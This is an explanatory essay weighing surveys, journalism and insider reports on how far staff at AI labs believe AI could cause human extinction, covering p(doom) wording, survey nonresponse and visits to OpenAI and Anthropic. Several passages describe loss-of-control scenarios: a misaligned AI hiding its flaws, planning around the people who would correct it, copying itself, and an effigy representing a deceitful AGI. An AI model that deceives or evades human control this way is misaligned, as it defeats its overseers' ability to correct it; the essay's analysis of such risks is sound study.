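# What Journalistic and Ethnographic Evidence Shows About Belief Inside AI Labs

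## AI labs, beliefs about catastrophe, and the sources on both

Many people who build advanced AI say it could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and they continue to build it. Outsiders learn about this belief from reporters who have spent time inside the companies, academics who have done fieldwork among the staff, and surveys, leaks, court records and employees' public statements.

In September 2026, the debate over whether AI could cause human extinction reached millions of people who had never heard of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Some readers took this for marketing ahead of a stock offering. Others thought the belief couldn't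 be real, because anyone who held it would be bombing data centers instead of posting on Twitter, the blogger Goedecke reports in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. Goedecke thinks the belief is sincere, because people who hold it have been writing about it since at least 2008, when it was still science fiction. That is a good answer to the crudest form of the marketing theory, though it applies better to the people who were writing then than to the many who have joined the industry since.

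### The labs and the people in them

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Most of the evidence on belief concerns OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are much larger than the word "lab" suggests. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had an expected valuation of $965 billion when it filed to go public, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

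Labs employ lawyers, salespeople and security engineers, but two groups of technical staff appear repeatedly in the evidence. Capabilities staff work mainly on making models more capable, for example through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Safety staff work mainly on reducing a model's risks. They test it for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside it and try to change how it behaves.

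The line between safety and capabilities research is blurry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, defined safety research as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks", beyond any reduction in risk that comes from making systems more capable. This definition depends on the main aim of the work, but the same work can serve both aims. Training a model to do what its user asks makes it safer in one sense and also makes it a better product, so two people doing nearly the same job can work on different teams.

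In at least one prominent case, the fear of catastrophe extended beyond safety staff. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September argument, says in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What they fear and what they hope for

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds them. Usage varies, so survey authors tend to write their own definitions. Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which is a higher bar than AGI because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

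The central fear is loss of control over a superintelligence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organizations, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The argument that this could happen starts from how developers make these systems. They train a model by adjusting it until it scores well, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a misaligned system has learned some other goal.

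Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. They had meant to teach it to get the coin, but it had learned something closer to going to that spot. Both goals produced the same behavior during training.

The mistake with the coin is harmless, but the worry is about the same kind of mistake in a system that can hide it, plan around the people who would correct it and copy itself to other machines. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold at once: the system is able to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it somewhere with the access to do damage. Axios describes the scenario that lab employees seem to dread most, in which AI starts improving AI faster than people can follow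 and becomes able to undermine human control before anyone has checked whether it tends to do so. Experts disagree widely about all this. Skeptics argue that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

People often conflate losing control of AI with being killed by it. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment, and that in that case "most people could die", as Axios quotes him. His wording allows for loss of control without mass death, and for survivors if mass death occurs. Goedecke writes that a misaligned AI might kill people deliberately, to stop them interfering, or incidentally, the way a road crew paves over an anthill. Goedecke ranks an engineered pathogen as the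 most likely method, followed by nuclear war. Some people also count as "doom" a catastrophe that humans cause with AI's help, such as a terrorist's bioweapon. That is a different failure from misalignment, since the AI may be doing exactly what its user wants.

The hoped-for outcome is as extreme as the feared one: cures for most diseases, vast wealth, and protection from other threats to humanity's survival. Goedecke writes that an AI powerful enough to end humanity is powerful enough to save it. Both the fear and the hope assume that superintelligence is possible and perhaps close, and there is little reason for either without that premise. People who accept it have to take both outcomes seriously, and which one comes true then seems to depend on whether somebody solves alignment first.

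The survey by Grace and colleagues shows the same pairing among AI researchers generally, most of whom may never have worked at a lab. Asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run results. A single scale from optimist to pessimist would miss most of this, because nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad still put at least 5% on something as bad as human extinction, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely put at least 5% on an extremely good one.

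"Apocalyptic belief" here means the belief that AI may soon kill or permanently disempower humanity, often held alongside hope for a vastly better world. The term fits because religious apocalypses also tend to join the end of this world to the start of a better one. It does not imply that the belief is true or false.

### What a "10%" means

People in the AI world often state their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on internet forums around 2010. It has a serious defect because it specifies neither the event nor the time span.

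Suppose two employees of the same lab both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The first means a 10% chance that everyone will be dead within ten years. The second means a 10% chance that AI will have either killed humanity or permanently disempowered it within a hundred years, and thinks the two outcomes about equally likely. The second employee's estimate for extinction over the century is then about 5%. If, for simplicity, that risk is spread evenly across the years, it comes to roughly 0.5% for the coming decade, a twentieth of the first employee's estimate. Most people who worry about this expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, and if both employees expect that soon, the gap narrows. A third colleague might mean a 10% chance if someone builds superintelligence, which implies a lower overall probability after allowing for the chance that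 nobody does.

The published figures have this problem. Hubinger's is for extinction within a decade. Axios gives Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, 10% to 20% for extinction, with no date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, gives Amodei's p(doom) as 10% to 25% and defines the term as the probability that AI destroys humanity, a narrower outcome than the one Amodei described to Axios. The essay *stop talking about p doom* appeared on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good by reasoning and evidence, and have funded and staffed much AI safety work. It argues for dropping the term entirely because people who use it are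 often answering different questions without noticing.

Even careful wording doesn't make p(doom) estimates precise to within a few percentage points. Grace and colleagues put three versions of the extinction question to different random groups of researchers. When the question asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. But when the question named a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. The narrower question shouldn't get the higher estimate, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause catastrophe. Naming the mechanism seems to have made catastrophe easier to imagine.

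Axios suggests that inside a lab, citing a 10% chance of catastrophe can be a way to express enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance that a plane will crash.

### Four things that "belief" can mean

The claim that lab employees "believe" in catastrophe can refer to at least four things: what they say in surveys, what they tell colleagues, what they say in public, and what they act on.

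Survey respondents answer questions that somebody else wrote, usually once and anonymously. They have little reason to lie or to think hard, and some may be forming a view for the first time as they answer.

Talk among colleagues is harder to observe. Coxon, quoted in Zeteo, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear. If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe. But this is one man's account on the day he quit. People may also voice more worry to each other than they feel if their workplace treats worry as a sign of seriousness.

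People shape public statements to suit their audience. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document an American company must file before it first sells stock to the public. In it the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that the concern exists "within our organization". Nolan called the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz, who thinks catastrophe likely, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it was trying to sound as normal as possible. Both reactions are reasonable, but the warning and its mild tone are both weak evidence of what anyone at the company believes. Listing a risk protects a company against investors who might later sue, and a company selling shares has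 reason to sound mild.

Conduct is also evidence of belief, including whether people stay at a lab or leave, delay a model or release it, or give up money. The skeptics were appealing to conduct when they asked why believers weren't bombing data centers. Conduct is hard to fake because it requires sacrifice, but it reflects more than how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. Two researchers may both put the probability at 10% and make different choices because one thinks that working at a lab lowers it and the other thinks it raises it. Someone may also be convinced of the danger and stay for the salary. So if a lab's employees behave as if nothing were wrong, they might doubt the danger, or they might fear it and think they are helping.

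### Where the evidence comes from

In embedded reporting, journalists spend days or months around a lab, watching meetings and interviewing staff. It comes closest to capturing how staff ordinarily talk, though the lab has usually agreed to the terms of the reporting.

Ethnography is slower than journalism. A researcher spends long periods with a small group, observing and interviewing its members, and can follow how a newcomer comes to hold a belief.

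Leaks and court records include emails, memos and testimony, most of which outsiders were never meant to read. They can show people making decisions, but whoever leaks or sues chooses much of what becomes public.

Surveys are the only source that puts the same question to many people, but a selection effect can distort the results because those who answer may differ from those who don't. It is easy to underestimate how large this distortion could be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a self-selected Harvard audience answered a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. The audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed. Slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the gap.

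Public statements include interviews, essays, resignation posts and prospectuses. They come with a name and exact words, chosen for an audience.

### Timeline

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London. Google buys it in 2014.
- **2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- **2021:** Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
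- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **May 2023:** The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- **Fall 2023:** Grace and colleagues survey 2,778 AI researchers.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman as chief executive. He returns within days.
- **September 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and Hubinger backs his warning in public. Christiano joins OpenAI's board.
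- **October 2026:** Anthropic publishes its prospectus, with its warning of existential risk.

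## What surveys show about how common the belief is

Nobody has published a representative survey of AI lab staff on the risk of catastrophe. The large surveys cover people who publish AI research, whether or not they work at a lab, and the two best-known results look contradictory. In one survey, half of respondents gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. In the other, only about 3% named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, as their greatest worry.

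The 5% comes from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported the 3%, from a survey run at University College London (UCL) in the summer of 2024. Two much smaller surveys produced higher numbers. One, published in 2025, surveyed 111 AI experts, and the other surveyed 59 people at a February 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk.

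| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 of about 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues; 1,321 of them answered this version | Probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June and July 2024 | 3,718 written answers, after 99,516 invitations to authors of AI papers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% existential risk |
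| Expert survey, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agree or strongly agree |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

### A probability and a worry

A researcher might think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity at some point and is nearly certain to fill the next election with fake videos. This researcher would contribute to the 5% median when asked for the probability of extinction, but may well write about fake videos when asked what worries them most, without having changed their mind.

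More than half of those whom Grace and colleagues surveyed thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about AI increasing misinformation, and about several other scenarios such as authoritarian control and worsening inequality. Katja Grace led the survey, which was run by the research group AI Impacts. In the group's *FAQ*, where she answers the survey's critics, she grants that AI researchers commonly seem to express more concern about other issues than about extinction.

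The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They read all 3,718 by hand and put each into up to three of 51 categories. "Existential risk" got 3.4%, but there were separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1.0%). One respondent wrote that AGI is coming and we aren't ready for it in terms of safety, and the team put that under "safety". Together, the five categories cover between 4% of answers, if they overlap as much as possible, and 12%, if they don't overlap at all. Some of those answers concern today's systems, so even 12% may be too high. Worries about what people do with AI, grouped the same way, were still much more common than worries about what AI might do by itself, with nearly a quarter of answers mentioning malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical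 use.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence, meaning that they worry about its use as one might worry about cars or the internet. The survey question doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a person's main worry doesn't reveal what they think is possible. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. Better evidence against widespread dread is that 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while only 9% thought the risks were greater. But people can see both large benefits and large dangers. In another survey cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

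The 78% in the survey of 111 experts is the share who think technical researchers *should be concerned* about catastrophic risks, and someone who puts the risk at 1% could easily agree. Only 21% of these experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with concepts like this. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether the arguments persuade people who meet them or whether people who are already worried go and read them.

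Survey questions about policy measure belief even less directly. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could favor this because they are worried about jobs or cyberattacks, without expecting human extinction.

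### Did the wording produce the 5%?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some questions, respondents had to assume that a machine will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather fund careful analyses of each risk, and doubts that most respondents were doing such analysis.

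The point about assumptions is fair, but it applies to only one of the two kinds of extinction question. Respondents had to assume human-level machines would exist when they divided up the probability of good and bad long-run outcomes. The question in the table is about "future AI advances" and has no such condition, so a researcher who thinks human-level machines are impossible could answer 0%. The median answer to both questions was 5%, so the assumption doesn't seem to have affected the answers much.

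Another critic, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, took part in the survey and later regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. But the version of the question in which Grace and colleagues named loss of control as the cause got the highest median estimate, so more specific wording wouldn't necessarily have produced lower ones.

Grace has replied to the general complaint, though not point by point to Dietterich. She told Scientific American that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. In the AI Impacts post, she adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. She concedes that the forecasts are inconsistent and says she wouldn't call them highly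 reliable. But she argues that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that the survey shows this to be false. That seems right only if the answers express real views, which is harder to establish.

The 5% median may not reflect much thought. Grace looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. AI Impacts uses this to show that worried people didn't pull the number up, and it is good evidence for that. But it also means that people who have barely considered the question tend to answer 5%. The median for extremely bad outcomes also stayed at 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the date by which researchers gave human-level machines an even chance moved 13 years earlier between the last two.

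In a 2023 experiment that AI Impacts discusses, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that nobody seems to have replicated this, and that a person whose real guess was one in a million would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. She also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. I think the safest reading is that many researchers don't rule out catastrophe, and that the exact percentage doesn't mean much.

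### The people who didn't answer

Even a perfect question leaves out everyone who ignores the email. About 20,000 researchers received the 2023 invitation and 2,778 replied. Suppose half of those, 1,389 people, put the risk at 5% or more. The other 17,222 might think anything, so the share among everyone invited could lie anywhere between two extremes:

- If none of the non-respondents would have said 5% or more, the share is 1,389 out of 20,000, or about 7%.
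- If all of them would have, it is 18,611 out of 20,000, or about 93%.

These figures need a correction because not everyone saw the same question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 1,321 people answered the version in the table. The versions went to random groups, so these people can stand in for the other respondents, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Treating everyone else as unknown would be too pessimistic. Half of 1,321 is about 660, so the range would widen to between 3% and 97%. Another option is to pool all three versions. At least 95% of respondents answered one of them, and every version had a median of 5% or more, which brings the range back to roughly 7% to 93%.

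Neither extreme is believable. To narrow the range, we have to assume something about the people who didn't respond, and AI Impacts offers several reasons to think they weren't very different from those who did. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety community.

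Uneven response rates introduced some measurable bias, in both directions. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher. Some people also decline because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts invited people who declined the 2024 survey to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected such research to have.

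Who runs a survey might also affect its results. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier poll, suggested that respondents were influenced by knowing that its author worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including that institute's, and all of them got similar response rates. She describes this as a practical attempt to get more replies rather than a careful experiment.

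Most of the researchers invited did not reply. If they were only half as likely as respondents to say 5% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%. For it to fall to 10%, only one non-respondent in 28 could say 5% or more, compared with one respondent in two. Nothing known about who replied easily explains a gap that large. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a substantial minority of published AI researchers would have given 5% or more in 2023, but less safe to say that half would have.

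The same arithmetic gives an even wider range for the UCL survey. About 126 of the 99,516 people invited named existential risk, so without assumptions about non-respondents, the true share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. AI Impacts puts the UCL response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Still, for the true share to reach even 20%, non-respondents would have to be about six times as likely as respondents to name existential risk, and there is no obvious reason they would be.

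### Safety leaders

Recruitment matters most for the summit survey. Its organizers polled people who had come to discuss existential risk, so the sample left out people who dismiss the subject. The lowest answer among the 59 respondents was 5%, which equaled the median among published researchers. The highest was 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

The question behind the 25% median asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause and didn't mention AI, so the median isn't a p(doom). One respondent wrote that most of their estimate came from things like nuclear war following a collapse of civilization. Others separated the two outcomes. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. The median therefore can't be compared directly with the 5% from 2023, even before accounting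 for differences in who was surveyed.

### The labs themselves

Some respondents to the large surveys work in industry. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writes that the UCL team's 3% was about the same in industry and academia, and the AI Impacts survey had a median of at least 5% in both. But industry includes anyone who publishes AI research at a company, and only some of those companies train frontier models.

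Lab staff may be more worried than the average researcher, because the labs exist to build AGI and people who think it is impossible have less reason to join. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In the UCL survey, researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). But researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. At most, these results suggest whether lab staff are more or less worried than other researchers, and they can't be used to estimate a percentage for OpenAI or Anthropic.

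*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) provides the closest thing to a poll of insiders. The US State Department commissioned the report from the company Gladstone AI, but it does not represent the department's views. It drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people, including "formal and informal contacts" at the labs. According to Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, Gladstone privately asked experts at the labs how likely they thought it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" before the end of 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%.

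Those numbers are startling for a single year, but "global and irreversible effects" doesn't have to mean extinction. Mowshowitz, in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), calls 4% to 20% "crazy high" as an estimate of existential risk for one year, but finds the low end reasonable if a catastrophe means something like a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage. That threshold may be too low, since a disaster of that size needn't be global or irreversible. It's unclear from the insiders' other remarks what they had in mind. One told Gladstone that a particular model might be persuasive enough to "break democracy" if anyone released it openly, which is a very different disaster from losing control of an AI. The year passed without any such incident, but even a 20% estimate implied an 80% chance of that.

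A range also doesn't show how common a belief is. Egan gives no average and no number of respondents, so 4% and 20% could be the lowest and highest estimates from fifty people or from three. Gladstone itself called the estimates informal and likely subject to significant bias.

The bias is probably toward worry. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, says in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that conversations with friends at the labs had helped shape his team's views before the project began. He also told Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, that Gladstone had become a clearing house for researchers who weren't convinced that their organizations would avoid catastrophe. Researchers who seek out such a group tend to be worried already. Their testimony can't establish how many of their colleagues would agree, but it can still be valuable.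 One said, for example, that their lab lacked the measures to contain an AGI even though it expected to build one soon.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, has tried something more systematic, an anonymous survey designed with Coventry University and open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. To keep out impostors, it includes trivial questions that only employees should be able to answer. AIWI promised a report, but as of June 2026 it had posted no results alongside the survey. The results may not help much here anyway, because the questions cover whether employees know of problems, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies handle complaints, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Employees with a grievance also have more reason than others to fill in a whistleblower organization's survey.

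*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports long interviews with staff at frontier labs and academics who had published on AI systems that improve themselves. They disagreed about the risks, the timing and even the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Because the interviewers deliberately sought a diversity of perspectives, the interviews are useful for learning what researchers disagree about, but the proportion who held each view doesn't show how common that view is among researchers.

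The 1,171 lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) are a large group, but their signatures don't show what those who didn't sign believe. A representative survey would have to start from a full list of employees, which only the labs hold, and pick names at random. It would also have to specify the catastrophe and the time span, and convince employees that their answers would stay anonymous even though their employer supplied the list.

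## What reporters saw inside the labs

Nobody has published such a survey, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both let reporters inside. Reporters can't establish what share of a company holds a belief, but they can notice who brings it up and what that person is doing at the time. The two best-known stories, about a bunker and a burned effigy, come from other people's memories, but reporters saw some of the less dramatic scenes themselves.

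### OpenAI from 2020 to 2023

Karen Hao reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (2020) that OpenAI's staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive, mostly as a fun way to bond. Their guesses varied widely, but in 2020 half bet that it was likely to arrive within 15 years. The vote is a rare case of a lab polling its own people, but it covered only timing, so it doesn't show whether employees who picked an early date were thrilled or terrified.

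They may not have been voting on the same thing. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalls people joking that every employee you asked would give a different answer about what AGI was or what the company was trying to do. The joke doesn't show how many employees disagreed, but if it was partly true, the vote had the same defect as p(doom), because it pooled guesses about different events.

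Hao wrote the profile for MIT Technology Review after three days at OpenAI's office and nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and other experts. Those figures come from a passage quoted in *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many of the current and former employees insisted on anonymity because they were not authorized to speak or feared retaliation. Hao mainly found a gap between the openness and collaboration that OpenAI professed and the secretive, fiercely competitive company she encountered.

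The belief described in these accounts is mostly belief in the mission. OpenAI's charter, which sets out its aim of building AGI for everyone's benefit, had taken on a quasi-religious quality, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), which discusses the profile. The company also tied pay to the charter, which makes employees' devout talk about the mission harder to interpret, because devotion was partly a job requirement. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* took the profile to show a company struggling with the pull of profit, with openness about its research and business, and with diversity. Nothing in these accounts suggests that people at OpenAI in 2020 lived in dread.

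Critics of the profile objected to its tone more than its facts. One poster on the forum agreed with Rao Kambhampati, a past president of the AAAI and an earlier critic of OpenAI, that it read like a hit piece but revealed nothing to justify one. Others thought Hao's main points were fair, since a company called OpenAI should expect complaints about secrecy, and its announcements did tend toward hype. One commenter wanted people to say publicly when an author had been uharitable, partly so that such authors would get fewer invitations and less information. That was one person's opinion, but companies do know that a reporter who hopes to be let back in has a reason to be gentle.

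Hao's 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, draws on interviews with about 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune (2025). With that many sources, she could reconstruct meetings she never attended. But people who agree to talk to a reporter known for criticizing their company are probably more disillusioned than the colleagues who don't reply.

The bunker story is about Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. He had spent most of his time making AI more capable, but by 2023 he was spending half of it on safety, according to The Atlantic's adaptation of the book, which Slashdot quotes. He seemed to people around him "both boomer and doomer", more excited and more afraid than ever. In a meeting with new researchers that year, he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and one of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied, "We're definitely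 going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and added that going into it would be optional.

The adaptation's source for the exchange is a researcher who was in the room, and Fortune's sources for the remark about its being optional are people who were present. But they were recalling speech, and a remembered sentence doesn't preserve the speaker's tone, so that remark might have been a joke.

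The reason Sutskever gave for the bunker was fear of other people, not of the machine. He thought that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology, and that the scientists who had built it would need protection. A bunker makes some sense against a foreign army but very little against a superintelligence that has escaped human control. He also assumed that OpenAI would build AGI and then release it. The story is good evidence that the chief scientist expected AGI to upend the world, but weaker evidence that he expected it to kill everyone. It also suggests that not everyone at OpenAI shared his expectation, since at least one of the new researchers had no idea what he meant.

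The effigy is more closely tied to the fear of misalignment. Hao's book recounts that Sutskever burned a wooden effigy at two company retreats. It represented an AGI that OpenAI had thought was aligned and then discovered to be deceitful, and burning it symbolized the company's duty to destroy such a system. Hao again relied on what others told her, though a fire is harder to misremember than a remark in a meeting. The ceremony shows what Sutskever wanted his colleagues to take seriously, but not whether they did. Hao sees the religious language and ritual at OpenAI as a way of coping with the weight of what people there believed they were doing. That is plausible for Sutskever, but some of the others may not have attached that meaning to the ceremony.

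### Anthropic in 2023

Anthropic had 160 employees when it invited Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, to spend several weeks at its headquarters before the release of its chatbot Claude 2. In *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism*, Roose (2023) describes interviewing executives, talking to engineers and researchers, and sitting in on product meetings. He had expected to hear about AI tutors and cures for diseases, but he writes that the staff "were more interested in scaring me."

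Roose felt like a food writer visiting a fashionable restaurant where the kitchen staff only wanted to talk about food poisoning. One employee told him that he routinely had trouble falling asleep because he was so worried about AI. Another said over lunch that there was a 20% chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within the next decade. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, and a history of the atomic bomb project was popular at the company.

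These people spoke to Roose directly, so his article doesn't rely on anyone else's memory of what they said. The lunchtime estimate also includes a cause and a time span, which many published p(doom) figures lack. It is double the 10% threshold that Hubinger gave in 2026 for extinction within a decade. But it is one man's estimate, and Roose doesn't say how many people he interviewed or how many of them gave one.

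Several things about the visit probably made the mood seem darker than usual. The company had invited Roose after a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up his marriage, so everyone he met could guess that he was interested in AI going wrong. He also came during the tense weeks before a launch, not long after the heads of the main labs had signed the statement on extinction. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told him that the gloom wasn't intentional. He said many people arrived skeptical of the long-term concerns and became worried when they saw how fast the models were improving.

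Roose also saw plenty of ordinary work. One group was discussing what to do if new users overwhelmed the servers, or if Claude threatened somebody and caused a public relations crisis. Dario Amodei said he constantly worried that the model would "do something terrible that we didn't pick up on". For a company about to release a chatbot, that could mean an embarrassing insult or the start of a catastrophe, and the same testing is supposed to catch both.

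The least worried person Roose met was Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, who said he was "not too concerned" and expected language models to do far more good than harm. Mann seemed out of place at first, but after spending more time at the company, Roose found that many employees thought much as he did. They worried obsessively about what would happen if powerful systems arrived before anyone had solved alignment, but they believed it could be solved. This is a good argument for long visits, since a reporter who left after a few days might have written only about the man who couldn't sleep.

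By the end, Roose found the anxiety reassuring and thought the rest of the technology industry could use more of it. He is open about having changed his mind, and he put the charge of hypocrisy to Amodei. Still, spending weeks among likable, worried people may make a reporter more inclined to see their worry as a virtue, and readers have to allow for that.

### Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

Two years later, Lewis-Kraus saw much less of Anthropic's building. He writes in *What Is Claude?* (The New Yorker, 2026) that the company allowed outsiders on only two of its ten floors. On his first visit, in May 2025, someone escorted him even to the bathroom. He returned over several months, always with public relations staff, whom he describes as "very gracious and gentle and firm" in Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026).

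The restrictions kept Lewis-Kraus from checking even a trivial detail. Claude was running a small shop in the lunchroom as an experiment, and employees had persuaded it to stock one-inch tungsten cubes, which became a craze. Lewis-Kraus reports that the cubes sat on almost every desk, but he had to rely on someone else's account because he couldn't enter the floors where the desks were. He did see the shop himself, including a bag of rotting potatoes.

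His most important finding about belief is the generalization, which he gave on Fresh Air, that almost everyone at Anthropic felt the company and the whole industry were moving too quickly and wished for some arrangement that would let everyone slow down. Some employees said openly that AI development should slow or even stop, and that they would welcome an outside force that made this happen. Others thought that if Anthropic held back, it would leave the field to less scrupulous competitors.

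Employees rarely tell a visiting journalist that their industry should slow down, especially when press officers are managing the visit, which could make the remarks more credible. But Anthropic's reputation rests on caution, so such remarks would hardly embarrass the company. People can also think AI is moving too fast without expecting it to kill anyone. And "almost everyone" can only mean almost everyone he met, at a company that had grown far beyond the 160 people it had when Roose visited.

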